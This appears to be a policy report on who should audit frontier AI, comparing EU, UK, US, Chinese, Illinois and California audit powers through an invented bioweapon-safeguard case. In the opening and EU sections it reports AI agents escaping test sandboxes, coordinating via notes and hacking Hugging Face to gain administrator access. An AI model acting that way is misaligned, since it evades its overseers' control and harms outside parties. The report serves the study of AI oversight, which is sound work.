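# Who should audit powerful AI systems: dividing audit powers between regulators, independent auditors and developers

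## What is an AI audit, and what powers make up audit authority?

An AI audit is a structured check of a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, ending in a signed finding. It is modelled on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's books and gives an opinion that investors can use. AI developers also make claims that outsiders care about and cannot check for themselves. A developer might claim, for example, that its safeguards stop a model from helping to make a bioweapon. Most of the evidence for or against that claim is inside the company, in test logs, source code and staff knowledge. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at systems no more than a year behind the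 best.

Who should audit AI systems became a pressing question in 2026. In July, OpenAI lost control of a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) while testing how well its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got past the barriers separating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In September, the heads of several frontier companies promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But by November, researchers were complaining that OpenAI's terms fell well short of that, according to Boise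 State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Evaluation, verification, inspection, audit, certification

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For the bioweapon claim, evaluators might send the model a thousand requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, some of them disguised as coursework or vaccine research, and count the answers that would meaningfully help an attacker. If they count 40, they have evidence about the safeguards, but no one can judge whether the safeguards are good enough until someone decides how many useful answers are too many.

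Verification is narrower and means confirming that a particular statement is true. If the company reports that it ran such a test in March, on the same version of the model that it later released, a verifier checks the date, the version and the result in the logs. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, uses "verification" for events that have already occurred and results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about future use. The bioweapon claim involves both. An outsider can verify that the safeguards stopped the testers in March, but the claim that they will stop an attacker next year is a forecast, and an outsider can at most confirm that it is plausible.

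An inspection is an examination of the thing itself, which here is the running system. The inspector would check whether the filter that screens requests is on, which customers it is on for, and which employees can turn it off.

An audit may draw on all of this, but it differs in starting from a fixed requirement and ending with a conclusion about how far the company meets it. ISO/IEC state explicitly that someone defines the requirements before the audit begins, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. For the bioweapon claim, someone has to decide what "stop" means before an auditor can assess it. The safeguards might have to defeat a novice or a trained microbiologist with a month to spare, and they might have to block every useful answer or only a complete set of instructions.

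Certification, which may come at the end, is an outside body's statement that the company meets the requirement. ISO/IEC calls such a statement a "declaration" when the company makes it about itself. Neither is in itself a legal guarantee, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the facts change.

Writers on AI do not keep to these definitions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for examinations of technology and company processes together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" more broadly, to include exploratory evaluations and continuing monitoring. When a developer announces an audit, it could therefore mean a week of test prompts or an examination of the whole firm.

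### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. A first-party check comes from the provider, in this case the developer, or from outside consultants who work on the developer's behalf and under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with an interest as a user, such as a drug company that tests a model's bioweapon safeguards before giving its chemists access. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

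In the same vocabulary, consumer-protection regulators are second parties because they represent users. For AI, it makes more sense to treat the state separately, because a regulator can hold legal powers that no customer has, such as the power to demand documents or halt a sale.

"Third-party" causes the most confusion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it, and "third-party" only if the organisation did not. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, to include auditors who may depend on the audited companies for income, although they worry about that dependence. In this looser sense, which is common in AI policy, a third-party auditor is one who is neither the audited company nor its customer, so a reader still has to check who chose the auditor and who paid.

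Choosing between external and internal auditors involves a trade-off. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that external auditors can correct a company's flattering account of itself but often cannot see its internal processes. Internal auditors see far more, but they are more likely to collude with the people they are checking, and managers can ignore their advice when it threatens the business. The paper concludes that language models need external audits, but that these will only work if the developer cooperates.

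### Auditing a model, a company or a use

Mökander and colleagues distinguish three types of audit. Governance audits examine the company that builds a model, model audits examine the model after its initial training and before release, and application audits monitor the products that other firms build on the model for as long as those products are in use.

Auditors would examine different parts of the bioweapon claim at each level. In a model audit, testers find out what information about pathogens the model contains and how easily a user can extract it. In a company audit, the auditor would ask who may run the model with its safeguards off, whether a thief could copy its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), and what happened the last time safety staff objected to a release. In an audit of use, the auditor might examine a single drug-discovery service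 whose owner has obtained an exemption from the filter.

The July attack is a good argument for auditing more than the models a company sells. OpenAI traced the attack mainly to an internal research model that it did not intend to release and that ran under weaker safeguards than its public products. Even a flawless audit of everything OpenAI sold would have missed it. Brundage and colleagues had argued for company-wide audits that January, reasoning that a model can do harm even if no outside customer ever uses it. They use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole organisation. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, reports that third-party evaluations had been narrower than this, mostly testing models through external interfaces before deployment.

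Particular uses of an AI system still need their own audits after the developer has been audited. An employer can set up a screening tool in a way that discriminates against older applicants, and the developer's auditor might never learn of it. Brundage and colleagues leave such deployers out of their scheme, but they argue that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model or system it relies on. Mökander and colleagues likewise want the findings at each level to inform audits at the others.

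### The eight powers

Audit authority consists of eight powers that determine what an audit covers, what the auditor can find, and what happens afterwards. They are the powers to order the audit, set its standard, choose the auditor, pay for it, obtain evidence, publish the findings, act on them, and supervise the auditors.

Existing auditing regimes split some of these tasks. Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes in high-risk industries, asking in each who develops the methods, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who audits the auditor. For cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, public bodies judge the evidence, oversee the auditors and collect evidence alongside the operators' internal auditors. Private auditors also help develop the methods. Stein and colleagues left out publication and enforcement for brevity, but both matter a good deal for AI.

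Whoever orders an audit usually also sets its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that after the July attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety research groups, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's timeline runs from 12 May, when an agent first left a note for other agents on an internal server, to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. The public has only OpenAI's account of these two events and the others outside the period that the two groups were asked to analyse.

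Whoever has the power to set the standard can decide the result before testing starts. A developer that writes its own definition of "stop" can write one it already meets. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria themselves, instead of confirming that the company passed tests it chose.

Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor tend to go together, though they need not. Stein and colleagues describe an auditor appointed by a public body as winning reappointment through good work, and one selected by the audited company as winning it through leniency. This picture is idealised and comes from the auditing literature, not from measurements in AI. There is anecdotal support from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors. She said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from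 killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators were telling her they had to be careful because they wanted the companies to let them back in. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that would bar frontier companies from owning their evaluators or tying payment to the findings. Under those two conditions, a company could still pick its evaluator and pay it a flat fee.

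An auditor gets access to evidence by contract or by law. Under a contract, the auditor sees only what the company agreed to show, but a statute can entitle the auditor to more. To check the bioweapon claim, an auditor with a contract may only be able to send prompts to the finished model, while one with statutory access may be able to read the records of every test the model failed.

The power to publish an audit includes the power to redact it, and some developers keep the right to remove passages from the auditor's report before anyone else reads it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, addressed this by stating on the first page that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they noted. Publication can also change conduct without a regulator's involvement. Mökander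 and colleagues cite a study that found commercial gender-recognition systems were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The providers quickly improved their systems after the findings were published.

Companies could fix that fault cheaply and had every reason to. Where the remedy is to delay a valuable product, publicity may not be enough, and someone needs the power to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has made this point about the current enthusiasm for outside testers, who she says "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic,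 wants to split the job, with qualified third parties doing the testing and a government agency having the power to block or withdraw a model.

Last, somebody has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects audit firms and disciplines them for misconduct. The proposed body would need final government approval for its standards and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

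### One claim under two audits

An invented case shows how much depends on who holds these powers. A developer, Marlow, claims that its safeguards stop its new model from helping to make a bioweapon. Tern, an audit firm that owns no shares in Marlow and does no other business with it, examines the claim and writes its own conclusions. The table gives two ways of arranging the audit.

| Power | Voluntary audit | Audit under a statute |
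|---|---|---|
| Order the audit | Marlow's board | The legislature, for every major release |
| Set the standard | Marlow's safety team | A public standards committee |
| Choose the auditor | Marlow | Marlow, from a licensed list |
| Pay | Marlow | Marlow |
| Obtain evidence | Tern may query the model | Tern may also demand logs and interview staff |
| Publish | Marlow, after removing passages | Tern; the regulator rules on any removals |
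| Act on the findings | Marlow | The regulator, which may suspend the release |
| Supervise auditors | Nobody | A licensing board |

Tern sends the model a thousand disguised requests and gets 40 useful answers, two of which contain a complete set of instructions. To pass the voluntary audit, the model must withhold useful help at least 95 per cent of the time. It does so 96 per cent of the time and passes, and Marlow publishes a one-page summary and releases the model. Under the statute, the committee's standard allows no complete set of instructions, so the model fails on the same results, and the regulator can delay the release until Marlow fixes the filter.

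Tern behaved honestly both times, and Marlow could truthfully describe either exercise as an independent audit. But the statutory version has its own weakness, because Marlow still chooses and pays Tern, and Tern would like to be hired again for the next release. Tern also decides which logs to request and how hard to question the staff. If it is too lenient and never finds the two complete answers, the regulator will have no reason to use its power to suspend the release.

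## What can governments inspect and order themselves?

A regulator that gathers its own evidence does not have to rely on an auditor the developer chose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the legal power to do this since 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. China's government also uses legal powers to check models, though mainly for the content they generate for the public. Britain and the United States have specialist testing bodies, but these get access to a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees.

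### The EU's powers, step by step

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring.

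If the Commission doubted Marlow's claim that its safeguards stop its model from helping to make a bioweapon, it would normally start by requesting documents. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documentation the Act requires Marlow to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission could therefore ask for the logs of every test in which the model gave useful help with a pathogen, but it would still be relying on Marlow's own records of those tests.

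If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, without having to show that the documents were insufficient.

Such an investigation might begin with a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts whom the Commission selects to support enforcement. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel must give reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it cannot demand anything from the developer directly.

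How much an evaluation can find depends on access, and the European Commission settled the details in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it require access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Its testers can inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation calls for it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. Switching off this logging would matter for Marlow's claim, because a company that could read the test prompts could adjust its filter to block those prompts and little else.

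The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through the EU's procurement rules. Marlow can object to an expert, with reasons, but the Commission decides. When the Commission assesses independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts the expert has had with Marlow or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Some flexibility is probably unavoidable, since many people who can test frontier models learned how by working with the companies that build them.

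If the evaluation goes badly for Marlow, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that the evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Springlex (2024) reproduces a recital that lists the same measures. These are legally "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Marlow could also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

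In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties, failing to answer an information request, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and, on request, let the developer see the case file.

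The EU's powers are weakest on publication. Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 do not require the Commission to publish an evaluation, and the experts it appoints must keep business secrets confidential. If the Commission fined Marlow, outsiders might never see the test results that led to the fine.

### What the Commission has used so far

Before August, the Commission depended on developers to give it access voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given it access to a model called Mythos after four or five meetings. A Commission spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked for access.

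Three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission sent its first formal information requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. It separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release.

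The letters were headed "Simple request for information", which sounds optional, but Article 101 makes failure to comply with an Article 91 request punishable. The Act lets a company decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, but it has no such exception for general-purpose models.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know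 what their agents were doing. This limits any power to demand documents, because a company may have no record of what its agents did.

Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step, so in early November the Commission was still using the mildest of its formal powers. Some news reports have nonetheless called these requests an investigation.

The Commission may also face a dispute over whether the Act covers the incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission could lose its power over the kind of model behind the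 July attack if a court rejected that reading. Even if a court accepted it, the Commission could act only after a model had left the test environment.

### When the Code of Practice requires outside evaluators

Virkkunen also told reporters that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The Act is less definite. Article 55 requires evaluation, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), but a recital allows this testing to be internal or external. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains a firmer commitment to external testing. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or by other means. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

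Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, will test a systemic-risk model. They can skip the independent testing in two cases.

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. Roughly, this means that it scores no higher on relevant capability tests, opens no new route to harm and has no known feature that would add to the risk.
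- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself. The second reflects a real shortage of evaluators, but a developer may also attract few applicants because it offers poor terms. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, with any external evaluators' reports or an explanation of why there are none, so the Office can question a developer's use of either exception.

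After release, signatories also promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The same exception for similarly safe models applies.

The Code leaves most of the eight powers with the developer. Marlow would choose its evaluators, agree their fee and decide how much risk is acceptable, though it would have to justify that last decision to the AI Office. The Commission's own evaluations under Article 92 are therefore an important check on the Code, but it is not yet clear how often the Commission will carry them out.

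### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department and tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. Neither is a regulator, and neither has a statutory right to enter a company or demand a model. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American body access to major new models before and after release.

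Legal power does not always bring access. In May 2026, while the Commission was still negotiating over Mythos, the British institute was the only European authority that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder. A developer may give access more readily to a body that cannot fine it, especially if it finds that body's expertise useful.

Developers can give governments extensive access by agreement. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the internal reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. CAISI tested an OpenAI agent and found flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company had an interest in presenting the cooperation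 as a success. Still, an evaluator with only ordinary customer access would have had trouble doing much of this work.

Both bodies can publish their findings, and in late 2024 they released joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard could help attackers, and a developer could deny testers access to its next model after a harsh report. Private evaluators have described the same worry about access. Testers don't need the developer's agreement to test an open-weight model, however, because anyone can download and run it. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025.

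Neither body can order a developer to fix a fault or delay a release. If AISI found the two complete sets of bioweapon instructions that Tern found, it could tell Marlow and warn ministers, but Marlow could still release the model.

The American federal government has more power than CAISI alone. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can compel companies to answer questions about their business, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. But this is a general power to obtain evidence from companies, not a system for examining frontier models.

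In May 2026, officials discussed vetting models before release, but by autumn the White House was emphasising self-policing. Technology executives signed an accord to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Trump then appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the financial markets regulator, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force.

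The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the force's charter, reported that the force will review the government's current reporting mechanisms for breaches, hacks and other incidents. It will also recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Neither the accord nor the charter, as these reports describe them, gives any agency the power to hold back a model. Congress would probably have to pass a law to grant that power, and several states are acting without waiting for one.

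### China's assessments

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can then inspect the service. The provider must explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how the algorithm works, and give technical help on request. If a provider refuses to correct a fault, or the case is serious, officials can order it to suspend the service.

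The state also sets the pass mark. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. To limit excessive caution, it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it ought to answer.

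This is only partly a state-run audit because, under the same document, the provider may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and the authorities review the results. The measures also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's internal research model would not be covered. A public model could also meet the 95 per cent mark on prohibited content without anyone having tested thoroughly whether it helps with pathogens.

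The table shows which powers each government has over general-purpose models. The column for Britain and the United States covers only their testing bodies.

| Power | European Commission | UK AISI and US CAISI | Chinese authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the audit | Yes, through its own evaluations | No, unless the weights are public | Yes, before a public launch |
| Set the standard | In part; Code signatories set their own risk limits | Only for their own tests | Yes |
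| Choose the auditor | Yes, for its own evaluations | Yes, mostly their own staff | In part; the provider may assess itself |
| Pay | Yes, for its own evaluations | Yes, for their own tests | Only for official reviews and inspections |
| Obtain evidence | Yes, including weights and source code | Only what the developer agrees to show | Yes, including details of training data |
| Publish | Possible, within confidentiality rules; no duty | Yes, within the terms of access | Lists of approved services, not full test results |
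| Act on the findings | Yes, including market restrictions and fines | No | Yes, including suspension |
| Supervise auditors | Only the experts it appoints | No | No dedicated system under these measures |

### The joint statement on independent evaluation

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from a group of governments signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They wanted qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

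Representatives of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. By October, support had grown to nearly 30 countries, according to a Finnish foreign ministry count reported by Jefferson Public Radio. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not among the original signatories, nor were Britain, France, Japan and India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

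The statement creates no legal duty, and "mandatory" describes what companies should put in their own protocols. The signatories did not settle who would choose the evaluators, who would pay them or whether they could publish their findings. A government could support the statement and still leave those decisions to developers.

Britain, France and Japan signed a second text on 9 November, along with six other states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains a general commitment to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would partly fill the gap in the EU's powers.

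The passage on developers is weaker. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already chooses its own evaluators and negotiates what they may see could keep that promise without changing its practices.

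## Which laws hand the audit to private auditors?

Illinois is the only US state that requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. In California, two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate who may audit AI but do not require developers to get an audit. Both states rely on private firms, which the audited company may choose and pay.

### How earlier bills lost their audits

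California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The state's Attorney General could have asked for the auditor's unredacted report. Several of the largest developers strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

California's SB 53, a compromise, became law in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. An earlier draft also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's similar RAISE Act does not require audits either. Advocates pushed unsuccessfully for outside audits in both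 states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. Without an audit, much of that verification depends on documents the companies write. If Marlow's framework promises a test of its bioweapon safeguards before each release, the public will see Marlow's summary of the test. If the test never happened, California might find out only from a whistleblower.

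### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois legislators modeled SB 315 on SB 53 but restored the audit requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with an equally capable model but little revenue must publish some basic information about it, but does not need an auditor. This saves small companies money, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue.

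From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which contains four main duties:

- to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to follow it;
- to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising the risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
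- to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models;
- to make no materially false or misleading statements about these risks or how the company manages them.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

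Because the framework must cover internal use, an Illinois auditor could examine the kind of unreleased research model that OpenAI blamed for the July attack. In Europe, lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such a model.

Illinois does not specify how safe a model must be. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own safeguards, and its framework has to describe them. If Marlow's framework used the same 95 per cent pass mark as its voluntary audit, Tern would have to report that Marlow had followed it, even though two answers gave complete bioweapon instructions. But if Marlow had told the public that its safeguards stopped all help with bioweapons, Tern could report that claim as a violation of the ban on misleading statements. Marlow would then have to show that it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

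But Tern might never find those two answers. The Act entitles it to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything Marlow publishes under the Act, but does not expressly entitle it to run its own tests on the model. An auditor checking compliance would probably spend most of its time on Marlow's records. Marlow may also insist that Tern read them on Marlow's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor that cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend its conclusions if someone challenges them later.

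The audit is also annual and isn't tied to the release of a particular model, so Marlow could release a model in February and receive the auditor's report on it in December.

### Who may audit in Illinois, and who reads the report

An Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting, and must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result.

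The Act does not define "financial interest". It plainly prevents Marlow from owning shares in Tern, but it is less clear whether it prevents Tern from earning most of its income by advising Marlow on safety. The Act also has no separate rule against an auditor auditing its own earlier work. The auditor must describe its conflicts of interest and how it manages them, so readers of the report might at least learn about the advisory work.

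Illinois has no licence for these auditors, no register and no board to discipline them. James and Chase Malackowski argue in The Korea Times that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". In their view, the big accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework but have yet to combine that with expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, they say, but test models rather than certify compliance. The Malackowskis founded an AI assurance company and would gain from the profession they call for, but they read the Act correctly on this point. They go too far in suggesting that it bars evaluators who have research relationships with developers, because it bars only financial interests. Auditors have about a year and a half to prepare between the signing and the 2028 start.

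The auditor's report must explain any significant departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the methods and evidence, and name everyone who worked on the audit. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

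The developer redacts the report and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to the redacted version. On this point Illinois's law is weaker than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, which would have let California's Attorney General see the unredacted report. Another provision of the Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. This suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit, though the Act gives them no routine way to do so.

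Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach. A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, far below the EU's maximum fine. Under the Act, a critical audit does not itself lead to a penalty or allow any official to delay a model.

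Penalties for breaking a framework also give developers a reason to promise less. A promise to "consider" outside testing is much harder for Marlow to break than a promise of a month of testing by two independent teams. The auditor may recommend improvements to the company's policies, and readers can compare its framework with those of other companies, but nobody in Illinois can order Marlow to adopt a stricter one.

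Developers may eventually be able to meet the audit requirement by following federal law instead. The Act directs the state agency to designate federal rules that a company can follow in place of the Illinois ones, but only if the federal rules require independent audits that are at least as strict.

### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 provides the supervision that Illinois lacks. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law applies to all kinds of AI, including hiring tools, but only to audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Tern would probably have to register to check whether Marlow was following the framework that SB 53 requires, but it might not have to if it only tested how well Marlow's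 model answered questions about pathogens.

To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, its certifications, a list of the California laws it audits against, and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards (Mondaq, 2026). The agency publishes information about each auditor and issues a registration number, which the auditor must include in its advertising. Registration is closer to a business licence than to a professional examination, because the auditor has to describe its methods but doesn't have to prove that they work.

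AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor may not take on a company if the auditor has any financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months. Its staff may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on the audit.

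Under AB 1405, auditors can take a job with a company the day after they finish auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), but legislators dropped that rule. An auditor who hopes to work for the company next year therefore has a reason to be lenient this year, though a long ban might discourage experts from becoming auditors in a field with few of them.

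Each audit report must set out its scope, results, supporting documents and limitations. It must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and recommend remedies for any deficiencies. The auditor signs and dates a statement that it followed the law, gives the report to the audited company, and keeps the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years. If a model causes harm years later, investigators could use those records to see what the auditor knew at the time.

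Members of the public can report misconduct by registered auditors. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, and the state's existing accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees will help pay for the scheme.

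### Independent verification organizations

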